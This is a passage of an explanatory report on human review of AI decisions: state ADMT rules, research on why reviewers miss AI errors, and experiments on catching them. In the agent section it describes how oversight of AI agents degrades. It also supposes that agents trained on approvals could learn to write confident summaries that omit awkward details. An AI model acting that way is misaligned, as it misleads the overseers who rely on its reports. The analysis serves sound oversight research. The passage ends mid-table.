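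### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, take effect for businesses on January 1, 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business meets the second condition if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

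1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a reviewer does all this, the software isn't ADMT and the ADMT rules don't apply. If not, the business must notify people before using the software and, with some exceptions, offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A business therefore has less work to do if it concludes that its reviewers meet the standard. The business initially makes that judgment itself, and a person it turns down may never learn that software was used.

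### Colorado's presumption

On November 19, 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules under the state's ADMT Act, which applies to outputs that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. In many cases where the decision-maker saw the output, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision.

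*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, software output is presumed to have influenced a decision if an employer uses the software to rank, score, classify or recommend a candidate and reviews the output before or during the decision. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

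To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. That person should have independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output", and should have had the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority to conduct their own review, and enough expertise in the subject. The employer can also offer evidence that it made a decision inconsistent with the output.

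Businesses objected to an October version, under which the presumption also depended on the output being consistent with the final decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption simply because both were right. This was a good objection. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, and disagreement with the output is now listed as possible rebuttal evidence. But this only partly solves the problem, because an employer whose reviewers rightly agree with the software still has to prove more than one whose reviewers reject its advice, even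 for bad reasons.

Colorado's statute entirely excludes tools used only to prepare information for human review in administrative work, for example by summarizing or translating it. Without an exclusion like this, the law might cover ordinary office software. But a summary that omits a candidate's most relevant job could change a recruiter's mind as easily as a low score, and the recruiter might never notice the omission.

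### Review after a rejection

If the act covers a decision, a rejected candidate is entitled, within 30 days, to an explanation that includes the tool's role. The candidate can then ask for human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in the review.

An August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The employer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from being steered by senior managers. It would also have to keep a record of the times of the review, the evidence available, the result and a written justification.

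Two of the draft's examples describe very different reviews. In one, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that she won't pay rent, based partly on old lease violations. The tenant can prove that investigators cleared her of some of those violations, and the reviewer has to consider this evidence because the software never had it. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the required minimum. This second review could catch a malfunction, but not a minimum score that the shop had set unreasonably high.

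The draft also treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign of meaningful review, which is unreliable because a careless reviewer can reverse sound decisions and confirm bad ones. Crenshaw wanted the state to require only what the statute does, which is a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. That would be cheaper, but Uber's risk team, as Uber described it, would meet that requirement.

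The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general's rules are not yet final. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

### Six common elements

The tests apply to different questions, but they overlap in what they require of a reviewer. The table lists six elements and what each would mean for a recruiter who uses an AI match score.

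| Element | Main sources | What it would mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | GDPR guidelines, AI Act, California, Colorado | She can advance a low-scoring candidate |
| Competence | GDPR guidelines, AI Act, California, Colorado | She knows the job and what the score measures |
| Information | GDPR guidelines, California, Colorado | She has each candidate's application as well as the score |
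| Time | Colorado | She has enough minutes for each application |
| Independence | Colorado | She forms her own view and can disagree without penalty |
| Record | GDPR guidelines, Colorado | Her employer can show what she examined and why she decided |

The tests leave out time more often than any other element, though an employer could hardly claim that a reviewer had considered all the relevant information in a few seconds. The AI Act's reference to "necessary support" may also cover time.

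The list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, but it has no clear equivalent to their condition of self-control. The closest provision in the AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but an overseer who knows about the bias may still be unable to resist it through hundreds of similar cases.

### One recruiter and 150 applications

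Suppose a recruiter receives 150 applications for one job, each with a match score from 0 to 100. She sorts them by score, reads the top 20 and invites five people to interview. She has the authority to invite anyone, but rejects the other 130 applicants without opening their applications.

For those 130, she fails every version of the test that requires a reviewer to consider information besides the output. In California, the software has made the decision without human involvement. In Colorado, her employer has no independent review to rebut the presumption. Under the GDPR, the rejections are probably solely automated, even though she clicked the button. If another company calculates the scores and sends them to the employer, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that this company may have made an automated decision too.

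The recruiter did read the files of 15 applicants she didn't invite, and her notes might show that she compared their experience with the job's requirements and had good reasons to turn them down. A recruiter can therefore be meaningfully involved in some rejections from a list but not in others. A company that checks only whether its hiring process includes a human will miss this difference.

To rebut Colorado's presumption for every applicant, the recruiter could read all 150 applications, which would take ten hours at four minutes each. Her employer could instead accept that the act applies, send the required notices, and review the cases of people who ask. If we assume that five percent of the 145 rejected applicants ask and each review takes an hour, the reviews would take about seven hours, not counting the notices. The five percent is only an assumption, but it shows why an employer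 needn't fear being covered by the act. If the score did affect the decision, accepting that the act applies is also more honest than writing up a review to prove otherwise.

All this evidence is about how she worked, so it can't establish whether she would have noticed a wrong score. Measuring that requires a separate test.

### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds three broad approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions. Others require that officials keep discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. A third group requires meaningful human input, which usually means the reviewer must understand the system and have the authority to overrule it.

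Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. In the studies he reviews, people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's advice is. They often follow it when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the result worse. Giving them explanations or more authority doesn't reliably help. If Green is right, a recruiter could have all six elements in the table and still accept bad scores.

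His second argument is that these policies cause harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. When critics point out that an algorithm is biased or inaccurate, an agency can reply that the algorithm only advises and a human makes the final decision. The agency can then adopt a tool that it could not have justified without the promise of human review.

A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court follows this pattern. A judge had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, before sentencing him to prison. Loomis could not examine how the software worked because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores if the scores did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. It relied on judges' discretion but did not require evidence that judges who read the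 warnings would give the scores the right weight.

Green's argument against the laws is stronger than his argument against human reviewers. People often review badly, but not necessarily in every task. A clerk who checks a statute number against the official text has a much easier job than a judge who must decide whether a risk score is too high. The laws rarely distinguish between such tasks, and none of the tests above requires an organization to show that its reviewers can do the particular job it has given them.

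### The moral crumple zone

When a review fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human takes the blame despite having little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on a misleading instrument.

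The blame is sometimes partly deserved. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticized Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that automation tends to produce. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea applies even though the driver was at fault, because the punishment didn't reach the people who had designed a job in which long inattention was likely.

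Laws on human review can make it easier to shift blame to the reviewer. A recruiter's name and written reasons help a rejected candidate challenge the decision, but they also help the employer blame the recruiter. Lovén's proposal to make license holders strictly liable for AI outputs they sign would have the same effects. An employer who wants to avoid unfairly blaming the recruiter should also record who set the recruiter's caseload, who chose the software, and what those people knew about its errors.

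### Evidence before adoption

Green would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all. It would also need evidence that the people it planned to appoint could oversee the algorithm as intended. The public could then examine these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

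In Nevada, this would have meant that before the department used the software on real appeals, it had to test whether referees could find wrong rulings in the 10 to 30 minutes available. If they couldn't, the department would have had to change the referees' job, use the software for fewer tasks, or drop the plan. It could no longer have defended the plan just by showing that referees had signed the rulings.

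The proposal has drawbacks. Public approval takes time, and claimants may wait months for decisions that a good tool could speed up. Voters and legislators may also approve a bad system because it saves money. Private employers have no obvious public body to approve their systems, though a regulator could still demand the evidence. Requiring evidence seems the most useful part of the proposal, because an agency or company could run the tests without a new democratic procedure.

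### A right to a human decision

There are reasons besides accuracy to have a person decide. Someone who is refused a job or a benefit may want to know why, offer facts the decision-maker lacked, and get an answer from someone who can change the result. On this view, people are owed a decision they can contest with a person who is answerable for it, even if software would make fewer mistakes.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day stand trial, but software cannot. This reason for having a human judge would hold even if the software never made a mistake, though it applies far better to a criminal sentence than to a decision about a shop's credit card.

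In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a human decide. People are biased and often can't accurately explain their own decisions, so a human's decision may be no easier to challenge than a machine's. Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He is right that a human decision isn't automatically fairer. But calibration concerns how a system performs across many cases. A tenant who can prove that investigators cleared her still needs someone to consider her evidence.

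The argument for contestable decisions also has limits, because reviewers see only the cases that people contest. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 50 people ask for review, including 20 of the wrongly refused. Even a perfect reviewer will correct only 20 of the 100 errors. The other 80 people may not have understood that something was wrong, or may have lacked the time to object. An institution that relies on appeals therefore still has to look for errors among those who don't appeal.

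People who do complain need reasons they can dispute. *Making review rights usable*, a comment Contestability filed on Colorado's rules, points out that a right to review requires more than an invitation to appeal, because people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. A rejected applicant who is told only "Your match score was too low" has almost nothing to dispute. If the employer explains that the software counted only three years of her experience, she can send proof of the other five.

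This defence supports a different job from the one Green criticizes. A person who hears an individual's objection has new information and a reason to examine the case, both of which are usually missing when someone signs hundreds of outputs that nobody has questioned.

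## Why reviewers stop examining what they approve

A referee who signs hundreds of AI drafts that nobody has questioned may read each one closely at first but hardly read them at all a few months later. Researchers have proposed several causes, which lead to different predictions. For example, a break should help a reviewer who is tired, but not one who has forgotten how to write a ruling.

### Rare errors

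People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

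The usual explanation is that searchers change their standards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds, one for how much evidence a searcher needs before reporting a target and one for how long she looks before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence and tend to give up sooner.

Raising the first threshold can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer misses 7 percent of wrong outputs and objects to 7 percent of sound ones. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she will miss about one error and raise about 69 false alarms. If her impressions of sound and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a much higher threshold would lead her to miss five errors and raise one false alarm, for a total of about 6 mistakes instead of 70. That is an improvement if a missed error does no more harm than a false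 alarm, but in a hospital or a benefits office a missed error usually does far more.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in searchers' evidence threshold, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than the calculated average, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every display whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get such feedback, so their thresholds may shift less than searchers' thresholds did in the laboratory.

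However, people do miss more at work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. Very rare targets can be even harder to find. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

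If the prevalence effect applies to reviewers of AI outputs, they will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as it improves, but fewer errors may still get through. In Wolfe's experiment, volunteers missed a target in 3.5 percent of all displays when targets were common and in 0.3 percent when they were rare. Most of this research concerns pictures, and someone reviewing a draft ruling may behave somewhat differently.

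### Fading attention

Attention can also fade during a shift. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators fill in a log to keep them alert, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Signing each output may not keep a reviewer alert either.

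If fading attention is the cause, the catch rate should fall during a session and recover after a rest. A changed threshold would affect the review of even the first output of the morning, as long as the reviewer expected errors to be rare.

Reviewers may miss rare errors partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 volunteers each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, volunteers reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the extra misses in the 10 percent group.

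This result seriously challenges the threshold explanation, though perhaps only for searchers who get no feedback. Dewis and colleagues gave the volunteers no feedback on their answers, and the threshold tends to shift less without it. A reviewer who never learns which errors she missed is in much the same position as the volunteers.

### Seeing the answer first

Even a rested, alert reviewer can lean towards an answer because she has already seen it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

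An AI's estimate usually carries some information about the right answer, which makes anchoring hard to separate from reasonable trust in the estimate. Suppose an insurance adjuster would have valued a damaged roof at $10,000, but reads the software's estimate of $16,000 first and settles on $13,000. If the software is usually accurate, it is reasonable for the adjuster to move towards its figure. Anchoring is only the part of that $3,000 shift that would have happened even if the figure carried no information.

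If reviewers anchor on an AI's output, it should matter whether they see it before or after forming their own judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. Anchoring should have this effect even when errors are common and the reviewer has plenty of time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses before consulting a system with those who anchor on its output. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a range and has not measured how many clinicians are near either end.

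### Too many approvals

Naito's formula for review capacity showed how an office can receive more drafts than its reviewers have time to read. Constant requests for approval may wear down reviewers' judgment even while they still have time to read every draft. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can develop long before any visible failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers approval of each decision the strongest form of human control, but says it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

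AI assistance can add to the workload. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer advice, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A referee who works out each appeal herself before comparing her answer with the draft would have the same problem. She can save time only by skipping some of her own analysis, which could be the part that would have exposed an error in the draft.

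If workload is the main cause, reviewers should spend less time on each output and catch fewer errors as the queue grows, and the reverse should happen when it shrinks. Extra staff would help in that case, but would do little about anchoring.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge is best known for arguing that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Emergencies also tend to require more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge noted concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned to run the process by hand. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

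*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. This decline would take months to develop, and a weekend's rest would not reverse it. It should affect newcomers more than people who had done the work for years without AI.

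The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics began using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 percent after. The decline is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

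*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, but after it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting level.

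This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a decline of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. Many of the doctors also used AI for only about 100 examinations, which may be too few to lose a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) instead reported that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors and used existing records. All three studies measured how well doctors find growths, which is related to catching an AI's mistakes but not the same skill.

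### When a check is not worth the effort

A reviewer may have the time, attention and skill to check an output and still decide not to bother. A simple model describes her choice. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* her own loss if she misses it, and *c* the cost to her of checking. She checks only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check finds 80 percent of errors and takes $4 worth of her effort, and a missed error costs her $200 through complaints or damage to her reputation. She will stop checking when *p* falls below 4 / (0.8 × 200), or 2.5 percent. The table compares three versions of the software, assuming each error that gets through costs the institution $5,000.

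| AI's error rate | Does she check? | Errors after review | Institution's loss per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 1% | $50,000 |
| 2% | No | 2% | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.5% | $25,000 |

Replacing the first version with the second makes the software more accurate but doubles the number of errors that get through. The change improves results only if the AI's error rate without review falls below 1 percent. Aghion and Tirole's principal also had less reason to study a project when her agent was better informed, but in this model the reviewer stops examining outputs all at once, so a more accurate AI can make results worse.

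The institution would want her to keep checking until *p* fell to 0.1 percent, because it loses $5,000 per error and she loses only $200. If she kept checking the 2 percent version, only 0.4 percent of outputs would be wrong after review. For every 1,000 outputs, her checks would cost $4,000 and save the institution $80,000.

Other causes of poor review can make her stop earlier. If she loses skill and *d* drops to 0.5, her limit rises from 2.5 to 4 percent. If instead a longer queue raises the cost of each check to $10, her limit rises to 6.25 percent, and she will not check even the oldest version. She also has to guess *p* from experience, so if she checks less, she will find fewer errors and may conclude that the software has improved.

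### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tests a more detailed version of this idea. In his model, the AI gives a recruiter a signal about each candidate, and she investigates only when the signal leaves her unsure. A more accurate AI leaves her unsure less often, so she accepts more of its mistakes. He proves that the accuracy of their joint decisions can fall as the AI improves from useless to good, then rise again as it approaches perfection. The proof assumes that a recruiter who investigates always gets the right answer, though he expects the conflict between the AI's accuracy and the recruiter's effort to remain without that assumption.

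He then hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and judge the candidates' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. One group had no AI. The other groups had AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always, and he told them which. They all practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted, and more accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

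| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| AI advice followed | – | 53% | 74% |

The recruiters with the better AI spent less time and followed its advice more often, as the model predicts. But the two AI groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, the group with the worse AI scored higher, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance (p of about 0.05). The experiment is therefore good evidence that recruiters spend less time when the AI is better, but only weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

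The times don't fit the model perfectly either. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as those with none, and those with the 75 percent AI spent ten seconds longer. If people simply worked less when they had help, the group without AI should have taken the longest. Perhaps recruiters needed extra time to compare their own view with unreliable advice, as the operator did in Bainbridge's example.

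Collins's more basic objection, in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), is that recruiters with the better AI would have been more accurate if they had paid less attention. They would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had accepted all of its advice, but they rejected about a quarter of it and were right only 74 percent of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two tools with different words as well as different percentages, such as "a few" or "some" mistakes, so nobody can tell what the recruiters were responding to. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time.

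His objection shows that the simple model wrongly assumes checking never does harm. Reviewers sometimes make correct outputs wrong. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of its errors but spoils 2 percent of its correct outputs will make the results slightly worse. Per 1,000 outputs, she would correct 16 errors and introduce about 20. An institution should find out how often its reviewers introduce errors before it urges them to check more.

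### Duty, habit and pride

The behavior of the recruiters with almost perfect AI is the hardest to explain by incentives alone. Dell'Acqua told them that its recommendations were right more than 99 percent of the time. Even if each of the 32 scored applications was worth an equal share of the $20 bonus, checking one could earn them less than a cent on average, while 20 seconds of their time was worth about 22 cents at their usual wage. The model predicts that they would accept every recommendation without reading the application. Instead, they spent nearly as long on each application as recruiters without AI and rejected about 15 percent of the recommendations.

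Part of the reason may be that he had hired them for an hour, so they saved little by hurrying. Reading applications was also their job, and professionals may feel a duty to do their job whether or not they gain from it. Pride in a skill can have a similar effect. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control.

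Experiments on rare targets suggest that motivation helps but may not be enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward than finding common ones. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence. Judging by its title, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found a similar benefit from motivation that doesn't depend on a reward. A larger penalty for missed errors may therefore persuade a reviewer to look for them without making her much better at spotting them.

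### Do AI agents make this worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, combines several of these problems. They summarize the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer using a coding agent, for example, has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, which interrupts her with requests for permission. To judge a request properly, she needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next action could damage. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it, so she starts to approve requests without paying much attention. As the agent takes over more of the programming, she also gets less of the practice that would help her notice a mistake.

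They cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which some experienced developers coped by trusting the agent's plan to describe what it would do, or by assuming that code was correct once it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss faults, as in the voucher example.

Developers may train agents on user approvals, treating each one as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Users would then find errors harder to notice, and their approvals would become even less informative.

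That cycle is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, not as something they observed in an agent. Much of their other evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and users' own reports, and the colonoscopy studies show that the loss of skill is still uncertain. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorize. That difference makes reviewing harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

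A user may approve quickly because the agent is usually right, so quick approval doesn't prove that the design is at fault either. Design still matters in the incentive model, because an interface that makes errors easier to find reduces the cost of a check. If the cost fell from $4 to $1, the reviewer in the earlier example would keep checking until the error rate dropped to about 0.6 percent. Mitchell and colleagues list many design changes that might help, but they did not test whether these changes help users catch more errors. An experiment could give people agents with the same error rate but different interfaces, then compare how many errors they catch.

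## What experiments show about catching AI errors

Workplaces seldom know which AI outputs are wrong, so researchers measure how often reviewers catch errors by giving them cases with settled answers and mixing wrong AI advice with correct advice. They have tested doctors, people who screen innovation proposals, and members of the public. The reviewers usually caught some errors but accepted many others.

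### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone.

Suppose an AI reads 90 percent of scans correctly, a doctor reads 75 percent correctly without it, and the two together read 82 percent correctly. The AI has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get better results if she accepted every AI reading. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60 percent and the pair's to 70, the doctor would be correcting some of the AI's mistakes but would do better without it. Schlicker and colleagues would allow either result to count as successful oversight, which is generous, because in both cases one of the two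 would be more accurate alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied a stricter standard to the combined results of 106 experiments, asking whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. On average the pairs did worse than that, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although they beat people working without AI. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, which is what most reviewers do. Pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so nearly all of them predate AI agents.

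Companies that test their own products often compare people who use them only with people who work unaided. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had security analysts sort emails that employees had reported as possible scams. Analysts who used Microsoft's agent were 77 percent more accurate than those without it, and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Microsoft sells the agent, but gains that large are hard to dismiss. However, these results don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes the analysts caught, because analysts who accepted every verdict from a good agent would also have beaten the unaided group.

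### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker and colleagues asked 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The participants had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

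As the AI's accuracy fell, the participants' accuracy fell too, from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block, then better than the AI but worse than unaided people in the other three. Unaided accuracy stayed about level, so harder recordings can't explain the fall. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

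The unaided figures come from half of the participants, who had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's advice. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such techniques could reduce overreliance, but judging first did not help here. In the last block, the people who had judged first ended up at 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the advice straight away. The two groups' patterns across all four blocks differed by a statistically significant amount, but the gap in the last block alone could be chance (p is about 0.09, estimated from the published averages and spreads). The experiment is therefore better evidence that judging first fails to help than that it does harm.

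Surprisingly, people gave up answers they had already put on record. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer abandoned a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues found that these participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the claim of 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

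In a single case, that would have been reasonable. Suppose a doctor classifies 75 percent of recordings correctly on her own and the AI really is right 96 percent of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are unrelated, the odds that the AI is right are

(0.96 × 0.25) : (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 : 1.

A doctor who disagrees with the AI should usually give way, but she should also notice how often they disagree. She would disagree with the AI she was promised about 27 percent of the time, and with the one in the experiment 30 percent of the time in the first block, then 45, 50 and finally 75 percent. Over ten recordings, nobody could reliably distinguish three disagreements from four or five. By the last block, the change should have been obvious to someone keeping count, but most participants still did not report it. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed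 to detect such a failure, since they can monitor results from many doctors.

Real malfunctions are often intermittent or subtler than a slide from 90 percent to zero. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. Because the mismatched pictures appeared in the same block as the AI's complete failure, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Training and skill

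Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3 percent.

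That gap of 11.6 points understates how much worse the doctors did when the advice was wrong, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it scored about 62 percent on the three cases with planted errors, 23 points below the first group. Since everyone in the experiment had AI, it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

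High skill may not protect people either. In a comparison described in The Transmitter, 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, by contrast, people who were better than the AI gained on average from working with it, and six readers are too few to settle the question.

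### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who miss an AI's error at first might notice it after seeing the outcomes of many patients. The study used an invented disease and an invented drug. Each of 105 doctors saw 60 fictional patients online. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

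The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug equally effective for both groups | Drug useless for both groups |
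|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
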